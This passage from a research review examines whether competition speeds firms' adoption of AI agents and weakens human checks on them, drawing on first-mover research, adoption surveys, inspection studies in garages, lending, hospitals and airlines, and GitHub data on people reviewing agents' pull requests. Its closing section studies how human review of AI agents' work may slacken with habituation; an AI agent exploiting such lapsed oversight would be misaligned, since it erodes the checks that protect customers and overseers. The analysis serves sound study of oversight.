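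If firms that paid for a tenth of the harm cut their checking as much without rivals as with them, low liability would be the better explanation. If they cut it only when rivals were present, that would be the most direct support for the third claim. The experimenters would need about 350 planted errors in each of the two groups to detect a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of errors caught, and more if the same few reviewers handled them all. They could also show some customers each firm's error rate, to test whether competition strengthens checking when customers have that information.

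## Company records: first movers, imitators and returns

Unlike participants in an experiment, managers of real companies risk bankruptcy and have to decide whether to buy an agent this year or next. Some feel they must decide quickly. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that within a year "the majority of companies will reach the same conclusion". Competitors who believe this prediction have a reason to buy agents sooner.

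Company records can be used to test some of the beliefs behind this hurry, but most of the records predate AI agents, which companies began to buy in large numbers only around 2025. Research on first movers began decades earlier, and much of the research on "AI" in companies is about older software that predicts or classifies.

### Does moving first pay?

Firms that hurry often hope for a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in profit, market share or survival from entering or adopting first. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, explained that a pioneer might get one by building up experience or patents before anyone else, taking the best locations or suppliers, or winning customers who later find it costly to switch.

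They also listed disadvantages of moving first. Followers can copy the pioneer's work at lower cost and wait until it is clear what customers want. When the technology changes, the pioneer may be too committed to its old equipment and methods to respond.

Studies in the 1980s put pioneers' average market share at nearly 30%, well above that of later entrants. Many of these studies used a database of large companies' business units that covered only businesses still operating, which created survivorship bias. The database also relied on managers to say whether their own business had been a pioneer, and people easily misremember a successful firm as the first. Many think Pampers was the first disposable nappy, for example, but Chux had already been on sale for decades.

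Golder and Tellis (1993) avoided both problems in *Pioneer Advantage* by tracing about 500 brands in 50 product categories through historical records. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was 10%. If that average counts failed pioneers as having no share, the survivors held about 19%, and leaving out failures would explain nearly half of the gap between 10% and the earlier figure of almost 30%. The rest probably comes from disagreement about who was first.

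The companies that led a category during its early growth did much better, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Golder and Tellis's results show that a firm could lead a market without entering it first. They don't show that a firm should wait 13 years, because Golder and Tellis picked out early leaders by their success, and other firms that entered at the same time failed.

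In a 1998 review, Lieberman and Montgomery argued that the best time to enter a market depends on a firm's strengths. A company good at research may gain by pioneering, while one good at manufacturing or marketing may do better by following. In *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage*, Suarez and Lanzolla (2005) argued that the speed of change also matters. A pioneer is most likely to keep its lead when the technology and the market both change slowly. When both change quickly, it may do well for a time but will rarely stay ahead. AI agents and the market for them are both changing quickly, so by this argument a firm has little reason to expect a lasting lead.

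All of this research is about firms that bring a new product to market. A firm that buys an agent to process its invoices is in a different position, because its competitors can buy the same agent.

| What might matter | A firm that launches a new product | A firm that buys an agent early |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Lowers its costs before rivals start | Helps if staff learn things that a later buyer can't get from the supplier |
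| Patents and scarce assets | Can keep rivals out | Rarely apply, since the supplier sells to everyone |
| Switching costs | Tie customers to the firm | Tie the firm to its supplier |
| Copying by followers | Rivals imitate the product cheaply | Later buyers get a tested agent and ready-made settings |
| New technology | Can make the product obsolete | Can make months of set-up work obsolete |

Suppose an agent would save a firm $100,000 a year. Setting it up would cost $250,000 now but $120,000 next year, after the supplier has fixed the common problems. By waiting a year, the firm gives up $100,000 and saves $130,000. It should adopt the agent now only if waiting would also cost it more than $30,000 in profit from lost customers.

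An early buyer can still gain a lasting lead if its AI improves with use. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen in manufacturing. Training an AI system is mostly a fixed cost, so a large producer can spread it over more units. Lower costs or better quality then bring in more orders, and the firm gains production experience sooner than its rivals. Such a lead is more plausible for a factory that trains a system on its own products than for a payments office that rents a standard agent.

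Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend their model to the case where AI raises output as well as cutting costs. In this version, each firm expects to take market share from the others by automating more. Since they all automate equally, none gains share, and the industry ends up even further above the level of automation that would maximise its joint profit.

### Firms that followed the crowd

*Customization or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) compared early and late adopters of total quality management, a set of practices for finding and preventing errors, among more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters tailored the practices to their own needs to become more efficient. Later adopters tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy by doing so.

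This supports the second claim, that imitation spreads adoption further than known returns justify, but it is weak evidence about competition because most American hospitals are non-profit. It is also evidence about controls, since the hospitals copied a practice of checking for errors. Firms could similarly copy an approval step for agents because auditors expect one, without working out which actions need a person's attention.

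*Chasing the Hottest IT* (Wang, 2010) studied 109 large companies over a decade. Companies whose names appeared in the press alongside fashionable information technology did not perform better, but they had better reputations and paid their executives more in the near term. Companies that invested in the fashionable technology also had better reputations and higher executive pay, but their performance was worse at first and better later.

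These are correlations, and admired companies may simply get more press coverage. But if the link is causal, an executive could benefit personally from an AI announcement that does nothing for the company. Company filings are consistent with such a motive. Karasan found that about 89% of the growth in AI passages was about something other than current use, mostly general or unclear statements rather than plans or pilots. Karasan cautions, though, that the text of a filing can't establish why a company wrote it.

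Wang's result for companies that invested is less favourable to the second claim. These companies may have followed a fashion before anyone knew what it would return, but they eventually gained from it, which makes it harder to call the adoption excessive.

Both studies long predate AI agents. Employees themselves operated the technologies that Wang studied, so a company that bought the wrong one mostly wasted its own money. An agent with access to payments can also harm suppliers and customers.

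### How many firms use AI, and which ones

AI adoption rates vary widely with the question asked. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score what large US companies wrote about AI in their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. A score of 1 meant no sign of current use, 4 meant the company used AI in production with explicit financial expectations, and 5 meant AI was central to its strategy and operations. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. In 2022, 5% scored 4 or 5. Technology companies made up two-thirds of those scoring 4 or 5 in 2025.

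Surveys apply a looser standard. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) links Danish company surveys from 2023 and 2024 to official records of firms and their employees. *Innovation without borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues) uses a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission.

| Firms | What counts as adoption | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, 2025 (Yu and colleagues) | AI deeply embedded in the business | 11% |
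| The same firms | Deeply embedded or used in production | 21% |
| US firms of all sizes, April 2026 (Census Bureau) | Any use in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees, March 2026 (Census Bureau) | Any use | 35.3% |
| Firms in 12 EU countries, 2025 (Baumann and colleagues) | Had invested in AI by June | 28% |
| The same firms | Any use, even very infrequent | 70% |
| Danish firms, 2024 (Pulito and colleagues) | Any use of generative AI | About half |

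A journalist could truthfully report that 11% of large companies have adopted AI, or that 70% of European firms have. A manager who sees only the second figure will feel further behind than one who sees only the first. None of these measures counts agents separately, so they don't show how much work firms have delegated to agents.

Usage records are more detailed. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. The researchers all work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. The amount of text the product generated for customers rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose about fourfold among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025, so roughly half of the growth came from existing customers.

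The fourfold rise is mild evidence that these organisations didn't adopt AI only to keep up appearances, since their use would then probably have stalled soon after the purchase. But a few heavy users could account for much of the rise, and generating more text doesn't necessarily create more value. Nearly all of this text came from non-agentic use, in which an employee asks for something and reads the reply, and such use still predominated in March 2026.

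The kinds of firms that adopt first are easier to establish. Among US public companies, Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT Enterprise customers were larger than other firms and spent more on research relative to their size. In Denmark, Pulito and colleagues found that firm size and existing digital systems predicted the use of most kinds of AI. Firms with many science and engineering graduates were more likely to use older forms such as machine learning, while those with many graduates in other fields were more likely to use generative AI.

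UK firms with more structured management in 2020 were also more likely to be using AI in 2023, according to official survey data analysed by Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *More than just plug and play*. The strongest predictor was monitoring, such as tracking performance against targets. Management scores did not predict the adoption of robots or specialised software, so they seem to measure more than a general willingness to buy technology.

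At least among the early adopters in this survey, firms that measured their work closely were more likely to use AI. That would be evidence against the third claim if the claim meant that careless firms adopt first. However, the survey left out financial services and took place before most firms could buy an agent. Routine monitoring may also do little to control software that can make payments.

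These patterns make it harder to test the first claim, that competition speeds adoption. If more competitive industries also have larger or more digital firms, those firms will adopt AI sooner for reasons unrelated to competition.

### Do rivals speed up adoption?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write in their closing discussion that competitive pressure speeds up AI adoption, citing a study of US public companies, *Forced to Change?* (Li, Huang and Shi, 2025). That study tested whether companies invest more in AI after the media report problems with how they treat workers, such as discrimination or unpaid wages. It did not test the effect of competitive pressure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the study correctly in their introduction.

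Li, Huang and Shi used data from 2010 to 2018, ending about seven years before agents became common. They estimated AI investment by counting job advertisements that asked for AI skills. According to the *Supplementary Online Appendices for Forced to Change?*, AI investment was about 15% higher in the year after a company's labour problems appeared in the media, and about 18% higher in the year after that. The appendix lists correlations among 17 variables, none of which measures competition. The main comparisons were also between companies in the same industry and year, which removes the effect of any pressure shared by a whole industry.

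Discussing the research in the University of Miami's *Labor feeling the squeeze from AI's advance* (2025), Shi said that if competitors have the technology, "you have to do the same to cut costs". This is his informed opinion about why the trend will continue, but the study did not test it.

Comparing industries doesn't settle the question either. In the 2025 scores from Yu and colleagues, 77% of software and services companies used AI in production or had embedded it deeply. The share was 8% for banks, 3% for utilities and zero for the group that includes supermarkets. Many utilities have local monopolies, so their low rate fits the first claim. But supermarkets compete hard for customers, and their group's rate was zero. Software companies also have the data and staff to use AI well, with or without rivals.

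Experiments with real firms provide more direct evidence. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey how many of their competitors used AI and robots, then gave a random half of the firms the correct figures. Most firms had guessed too low. When firms raised their estimate of competitors' future adoption by one percentage point, their own planned adoption of robots rose by about 0.7 points. The researchers found no significant effect on planned AI adoption but could not rule out a modest one.

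Baumann and colleagues ran a similar experiment in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries, and this time planned AI investment did respond. They asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. On average, firms underestimated the share in their own country by 14 percentage points. The researchers then gave half of the firms the true figures and asked every firm how much of its investment over the next year would go to AI. Firms that had seen the figures planned to put 10.1% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.3% for the others.

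When a firm's estimate of the share of domestic peers investing in AI rose by one percentage point, the share of its own investment planned for AI rose by 0.57 points. A higher estimate for foreign firms had no clear effect. Baumann and colleagues chose at random who received the figures about other firms, so they can show what adoption rates alone could not, that beliefs about those firms changed the plans.

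This is the best evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't fully separate competition from learning. A firm might invest more because it fears losing customers, or because it infers that AI works well for firms like itself. Even a monopolist could learn in this way. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in less concentrated markets, which they call suggestive evidence that competition plays a part. Learning could also explain this result, because competitors in a market with many small firms may resemble one another more closely, so that each can learn more from what the others do.

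The experiment also measured planned rather than actual spending. A manager who has just read that competitors are investing may give a higher figure to avoid looking behind the times. But if that were the whole explanation, news about German or French firms should probably have raised the figure too. Checking what the same firms spent a year later would be a better test.

The firms underestimated their competitors' use of AI, whereas managers carried away by hype would have overestimated it. Accurate information about rivals was enough to increase these firms' planned investment. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra investment was worthwhile, so it gives little direct support to the second claim. Its questions also covered AI in general, although many firms could already buy agents, and didn't address how firms would check an agent's work.

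### Losses first, growth later

Managers who hurry also tend to assume that AI will pay off soon. McElheran and colleagues tested this assumption in American manufacturing, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. Their data predate generative AI and end about four years before agents became common. A typical AI system at the time might have checked photographs of finished parts for defects.

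Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. For each standard deviation increase in an index of AI use, output relative to all inputs was 1.33% lower than at otherwise similar plants. This might understate the loss, because plants that expected to benefit most were probably more likely to adopt AI. McElheran and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect for plants whose adoption depended on having people with the right skills, and found a loss of about 44%. They stress that this estimate doesn't apply to digitally advanced plants, which would have adopted AI anyway.

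The plants showed other signs of a difficult adjustment. They held more unfinished goods, bought more industrial robots and employed fewer people in the short term.

Later results were better. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8%, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Economists call this pattern of early losses followed by gains a J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

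The growth figures cover only firms that survived. If greater AI use also caused one more firm in every hundred to close, and those firms were of average size, the lost jobs would cancel out the 0.8% growth.

Yu and colleagues found a similar curve in the profits of large companies outside the technology sector. Running AI pilots was associated with a net profit margin 2.7 percentage points lower than having little or no AI, while deep integration was associated with a margin 12.6 points higher. Technology companies had no clear early dip, and deep integration was associated with a smaller gain of about 5 points.

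A gain of 12.6 points would roughly double the average company's margin, which was about 12%. AI is unlikely to have caused that increase alone, especially since Yu and colleagues found no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee. Only 19 companies outside technology had integrated AI deeply, and they may have had the most to gain. The early dip is also uncertain, because it shrank to 1.7 points, which could easily be chance, when Yu and colleagues compared companies with others in the same sector and year. The later gain remained in that comparison.

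This kind of comparison also can't show harm that a whole industry shares, such as the demand lost to layoffs in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. If every firm in an industry lost the same amount, the firms that used AI most could still look more profitable than the rest.

Investors' reactions give firms another reason to adopt AI quickly. Technology companies that adopted AI had market values about 13% to 15% higher, relative to their assets, than those with little or no AI. Most of this difference disappeared when Yu and colleagues compared companies within the same sector and year, so investors seem to have rewarded the sector more than the individual adopters. They did reward some individual companies, such as the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose by more than 600% after it announced that it would become "NewBird AI", before it could show any results.

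If the early dip is real, it could weaken oversight. A company that has just paid for an agent may look worse than its competitors for a year or more, and its managers may then seek quick savings. Human review is an obvious thing to cut, because its cost is visible every month and its benefit is not. Finance professionals who were behind in the ranking experiments took more risk, but none of these company studies tests whether managers cut reviews during the dip.

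McElheran and colleagues come closest, finding that older plants suffered most of the productivity loss. These plants gave up structured management practices that had made them more productive, which can explain about half of their loss. Such practices include ways of making problems visible and letting workers deal with exceptions as they arise. In the UK, firms that monitored their work closely were more likely to adopt AI. The two findings come from different countries, years and kinds of AI, so they can't establish a sequence, but firms may adopt AI because they are well managed and then let some of that management lapse.

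Some plants may have dropped a practice because they had something better, such as a camera that inspects parts more reliably than people do. But the fall in productivity suggests that at many older plants the new arrangement was worse, at least at first. These practices are also broader than the access limits and approvals a firm needs for an agent.

Even so, this is the strongest sign in company records that adopting AI can weaken the way a firm checks its own work. It supports only part of the third claim, that competitive pressure causes the weakening. McElheran and colleagues link the loss of these practices to AI use and plant age, and an old plant with no competitors might have dropped them too.

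## Competition and weakened checks in other industries

No data on AI agents yet isolate the effect of competition on controls. Economists have measured that effect in older industries, among garages, lenders, rating agencies and hospitals, which all carry out checks as part of their work. Competition weakened the checks in some of these industries and improved quality in others.

### Car inspections in New York

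New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most garages also do repairs, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year per car, so keeping a customer is worth far more than the fee. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to come back the next year.

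"Customer-Driven Misconduct" analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It measured competition by the number of other garages within 0.2 miles, and leniency by the share of cars that passed, after adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this means about one in eighty cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

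The higher pass rates look more like a result of cheating than of cleaner cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also leaves some of the computer's self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks in cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one in newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and barely changed the rate for newer ones. Rivals also made no clear difference to the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around.

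At garages that test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each garage nearby. These garages have no customers to lose, so competition should not affect their pass rates, and the fall suggests that areas with many garages differ in ways the study did not capture. If those differences also lowered pass rates at public garages, competition has a larger effect than the study estimates. Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't prove causation, because garages choose where to open.

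They also conclude that new garages lead a "race to the bottom", but by these estimates new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had five or more rivals nearby, and the average was 1.6. New garages responded to each rival about four times as strongly, but they started out stricter, with a pass rate almost one point lower where they had no rivals. A startup built around agents might likewise be careful when it has few competitors and become careless when it has many.

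Competition probably explains only a small part of the cheating by New York's garages. Bennett and colleagues estimate that it accounted for at least 39,000 wrongful passes in four years. Earlier research, much of it on an older test that was easier to cheat, found that garages passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. At those rates, New York's garages would have wrongly passed between about 490,000 and two million cars, and the 39,000 would be 2% to 8% of the total. The true share could be higher, since a garage with no rival within two blocks may still have a competitor half a mile away. The low risk of punishment may matter more than competition. In 2010 the state revoked or suspended 175 inspection licences, only about 1.5% of the number of garages in the study.

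### Bond ratings and mortgages

A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. Moody's and S&P dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings predicted default less accurately and matched the yields that investors demanded less closely.

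The main doubt is whether Fitch caused the decline, because it may have gained business in industries where ratings were changing anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the evidence with controls for this problem in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), so the original result should not be treated as settled.

Mortgage lending is closer to the case of AI agents because a lender's check on a borrower is an internal control, not the product the lender sells. In a 2008 draft of *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven found that American lenders relaxed their standards before the subprime crisis when large new lenders entered their area. Another early version linked larger declines in standards to increases in the number of competing lenders.

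The version published in 2012 emphasises demand instead. Lenders turned down a smaller share of applicants where demand for credit grew faster, and gave less weight there to applicants' loan-to-income ratios. A local boom can attract both borrowers and new lenders, so the study is weaker evidence about competition than its early versions suggest. The 2008 draft also found that standards fell more where lenders sold more of their loans to investors. A lender that sells a loan passes on much of the risk of default, so it has less reason to check the borrower even if it has no rivals.

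### Owners who can no longer afford their principles

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how competition could weaken checks even at firms whose owners value them. He assumes that owners choose more ethical conduct when they are richer. If competitors cut their costs by behaving unethically, prices fall, the owner's income falls, and the owner chooses less ethical conduct. Shleifer applies this argument to child labour, corruption, executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities.

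Suppose the owner of a payments company earns $500,000 a year and spends a tenth of it on checks that protect other people but don't pay for themselves. Competitors then drop similar checks and cut their prices, and the owner's income falls to $100,000. A tenth of that pays for only a fifth as many checks as before, even though the price of a check and the company's liability haven't changed.

In the earlier calculation, the number of competitors did not by itself change how much checking a firm will pay for. Shleifer's argument gives a reason why it might, but only for checks that a firm pays for on principle. A check that saves the firm more than it costs is still worth having when profits fall.

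Shleifer also explains why some misconduct is hard to detect. When an importer bribes an official to reduce a tariff, both of them gain and neither has a reason to report it. The same is true of a driver and a lenient garage.

Shleifer is sceptical that markets correct such behaviour, because a careful firm may not survive long enough for customers to reward it. Moral persuasion works better on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, than on subcontractors with none. Regulation often fails where enforcement is weak. But he expects competition to improve conduct in the long run by making societies richer and more willing to pay for ethical behaviour. That could take decades, so it would do little to help suppliers whose invoices AI agents misread in the meantime.

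Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the general claim. In their theory, intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions, although it may lower standards at non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers. Thanassoulis (2022) shows, also in theory, that a market of many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. A false entry in a log seems unlikely to provoke much emotion, so the second protection may be weak for routine work by AI agents.

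### Hospitals that competed for patients

In 2006 the English government began encouraging hospitals to compete for patients at fixed prices. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals in areas where competition was more and less feasible, before and after the reform. Where competition was more feasible, patients became less likely to die, and the cost of treating them did not rise.

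The comparison assumes that the two groups of hospitals would otherwise have changed in the same way. Hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities, where care may have been improving for other reasons. Death rates also measure the results of care, not how carefully hospitals check it, though poor checking should lead to more deaths.

An earlier reform had the opposite result. In the 1990s the bodies that paid for care chose among hospitals on patients' behalf and could bargain over price. Burgess, Gossage and Propper used differences in competition between places and over time in *Competition and Quality*, and found that competition appeared to go with higher death rates after heart attacks. If buyers could easily compare prices but not survival rates, hospitals would have had a reason to save money on care. This explanation fits the difference between the two periods, but medicine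 and hospital funding also changed between them.

English hospitals after 2006 and New York garages both had fixed prices, so fixed prices cannot explain the difference between them. Because neither could compete on price, both had to offer something else that customers wanted, which was survival for patients and a passing result for drivers.

### Airlines short of money

Competition and financial trouble often occur together, but they can affect safety differently. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, comparing each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year (the share of revenue left after operating costs). When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, the expected accident rate was 7.4% lower, which is about as much as the industry's rate typically fell in a year.

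The relationship between profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so poor management that hurts both probably doesn't fully explain it. The relationship seemed strongest at smaller airlines and was unclear at the largest. But airlines averaged only 1.3 accidents a year, too few for Rose to establish from accidents alone that small and large airlines really differed. The difference was clearer in data on less serious incidents, though some airlines may have reported these more fully than others.

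The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, which allowed new competitors in. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards, but better aircraft or air traffic control could have hidden some harm from competition. Competition could also have made flying riskier at the small airlines whose profits it reduced. Airlines can also lose money because of fuel prices or poor management, so weak controls at a struggling firm aren't enough to show that competition was the cause.

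According to Brigham Young University, Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, and most at risk of an accident when they were close to their profit target. Rose's results would suggest the most danger at the least profitable airlines, but Madsen's suggest that an airline just short of its target may be tempted to save a little on safety. This fits the earlier point that dropping an approval step suits a firm that is only slightly behind.

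### Inspections that firms could afford

Managers often say they couldn't survive with stricter checks than their competitors have. Workplace safety inspections are a good test of this claim, because an inspected firm may have to spend money on safety while its rivals do not. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected California workplaces with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study reports that injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no harm to sales, employment, credit ratings or the chance of staying in business.

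The regulator chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from. They had to build the comparison group by matching, and some firms in that group may have differed from the inspected ones. The Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence of cause and effect as moderate.

The same researchers later studied a national programme that used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Again there was no significant effect on business outcomes. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an inspection reduced serious injuries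 by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. Arnold Ventures' estimate was 0.8 injuries, but it did not adjust for comparison workplaces that the regulator inspected later. Each inspection cost $3,400, so the regulator spent between about $1,400 and $4,300 for each serious injury prevented.

None of these studies varied the level of competition, so they can't show how it affects checking. But they weaken the excuse that a firm with stricter checks than its rivals will lose out. That excuse may be more justified for AI agents, because having a person read every payment costs a firm much more than an occasional inspection. Auditing a sample of the agent's work would be more comparable to an occasional inspection.

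### When competition strengthens a check

Customers will reward a check if they want it, can see how good it is, and would bear the harm without it. A simple formula, which does not come from any of these studies, combines the three conditions. The profit a firm gains through its customers from a little more checking is:

t × m × (s × h × H − d)

Here H is the harm that the extra checking prevents for each customer served, h is the share of that harm the customer would bear, and s is the share of that protection the customer can see. The burden of the checking on the customer, such as a delay or an unwelcome refusal, is d. The firm earns m from each customer and gains t customers for each dollar of extra value it offers them.

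Suppose a check prevents $5 of harm and costs the customer $1 in delay. If the customer would bear all the harm and can see all the protection, the check is worth a net $4 to them and helps the firm win business. If the customer sees only a tenth of the protection, or would bear only a tenth of the harm, they value the protection at 50 cents, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the firm gains customers by dropping the check.

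More competition raises t, because customers can switch more easily, and so strengthens whichever incentive was already there. When firms set their own prices, competition may also reduce m, because each customer becomes worth less. Garages and English hospitals after 2006 had fixed prices, so they may have responded more strongly to competition than most firms that use agents would.

| Industry | Does the customer want the check? | Can the customer see its quality? | Does the customer bear the harm? | Result with more competition |
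|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | No, if the car might fail | They see mainly the result | Very little of it | More cars passed |
| Bond ratings | Issuers want high ratings | Issuers can compare ratings | Investors bear most of it | Ratings became less accurate, though the cause is disputed |
| Mortgages | Borrowers want approval | Hardly | They share it with lenders and investors | Standards fell, though demand may explain it |
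| English hospitals, 1990s | Buyers also wanted to save money | Poorly | Patients did, not the buyers | More deaths after heart attacks |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Fewer deaths |
| US airlines after 1978 | Yes | Seldom | Yes, along with the airline | No increase in accident risk |

The entries under the three conditions are judgements made after the results were known, so the table illustrates the conditions but can't test them. Airlines fit least well, because passengers can't inspect an engine. Government inspectors, insurers and employees can do some of the checking for them, and an airline bears a large loss itself if one of its planes crashes.

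### Three uses of agents

When an agent writes internal software, the user is usually another department of the same firm. That department suffers when the software fails. It notices a crash immediately, but may not notice a security flaw until somebody exploits it. Competition for outside customers affects checks on this software only indirectly, through budgets and deadlines. It should therefore do little to weaken tests that catch obvious failures, but more to weaken the slow code review that might reveal a hidden flaw. The danger is greater if the software holds customers' records, because customers would bear much of the harm without knowing whether anybody had reviewed the code.

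Customers care whether an AI agent's answers are right, but they can't always recognise mistakes. A shopper who gets the wrong delivery date will know within a week, but a homeowner wrongly told that a policy covers flooding may not find out for ten years. Both notice immediately if a human check makes them wait. Competition should therefore improve checks on the delivery date and weaken checks on the insurance advice, even when the same agent gives both answers.

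Customers also sometimes prefer a wrong answer. If an agent grants refunds too easily, the firm loses money, so it has its own reason to stop this. But if a mortgage broker's agent helps an applicant overstate their income, the applicant and the broker both gain at the lender's expense, much like the driver and the garage.

Job screening meets the conditions least well. The employer is the customer, but wrongly rejected applicants bear most of the harm. Suppose an agent rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, including 50 who should have reached an interview. The employer meets the other 100, finds several good candidates and has no reason to complain. A screening company that paid people to reread the 900 applications would have to charge more or earn less, and its customers would see little difference. Competition between screening companies is therefore likely to weaken human review of rejections,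 unless rejected applicants can sue successfully or employers demand evidence about the applicants they never met.

An employer could get some of that evidence by interviewing 90 randomly chosen rejected applicants, and would find about five who should have got through. Researchers could use the same method to compare screening companies with many competitors to those with few. If both groups wrongly rejected equally few people and reread the same number of applications, the three conditions' prediction that competition weakens checks would have failed in the case where it is clearest.

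## Records of how people review agents' work

Researchers have used software project records to study whether people check agents' work less carefully as they get used to them. The results conflict, mostly because the studies count different things.

### What a pull request records

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a shop's checkout page. The agent edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which shows every proposed addition and deletion. Automatic tests usually run first. A reviewer can then comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve the request, and the code may go through several revisions before somebody merges it. Researchers take most of the public records of these reviews from GitHub, a website that hosts millions of software projects.

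Researchers can use these records to calculate review coverage, the share of changes that a person reviewed. Review depth, or how carefully the person checked, is harder to measure, so researchers count comments and rounds of revision, or the hours before approval. But a reviewer who reads 300 lines carefully and finds nothing wrong may leave the same record as one who approves them unread.

### Do reviewers get used to agents?

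The experiments on complacency were too short to show habituation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, made over seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each done at least ten. They put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths.

Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% of the time in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

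These are percentages of reviews, and one pull request can have several reviews. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of 33%, compared with 50% for one who comments once and then approves. Some of the rise could therefore be because changes needed fewer rounds of comments, not because more of them were approved.

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations. Each person's experience predicted approval better than the date did, whereas the date should have been the better predictor if agents had improved for everybody. The typical pull request did not get smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

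Some of these tests are weak. Every reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. The rise was clear only for people reviewing GitHub's Copilot, and the changes for three other agents could have been due to chance.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge the most important gap, that they had no measure of code quality. They argue that the fall in comments points to habituation, because reviewers with good reasons to trust an agent would approve more often but inspect just as closely. However, reviewers often comment to report a problem, so better code would get fewer comments even if they were just as careful. As they gained experience, reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions, which would improve the code.

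The typical delay between opening a pull request and reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time when nobody was looking at the request, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent on it. The study is good evidence that reviewers changed their behaviour with experience, but much weaker evidence that they let more faults through.

Later changes to agents' code could help show how carefully people reviewed it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) found that people modify agents' code less often than human-written code, but a larger share of the modifications correct faults. This doesn't show whether careless review let the faults through, and people may also modify agents' code less often because they avoid changing code they don't understand.

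### More reviews, but by whom?

By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agent-written changes became more common across 2,860 public projects that used both agents and human authors. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written changes had no human review. By February 2026 this share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the stable rate of about 14% for human-written changes.

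Agarwal and colleagues present this as contrary to the habituation result, but both could be true. A project can start requiring a review of every change while its reviewers pay less attention to each one. The two studies also overlap by only a few months, because the habituation data end in July 2025.

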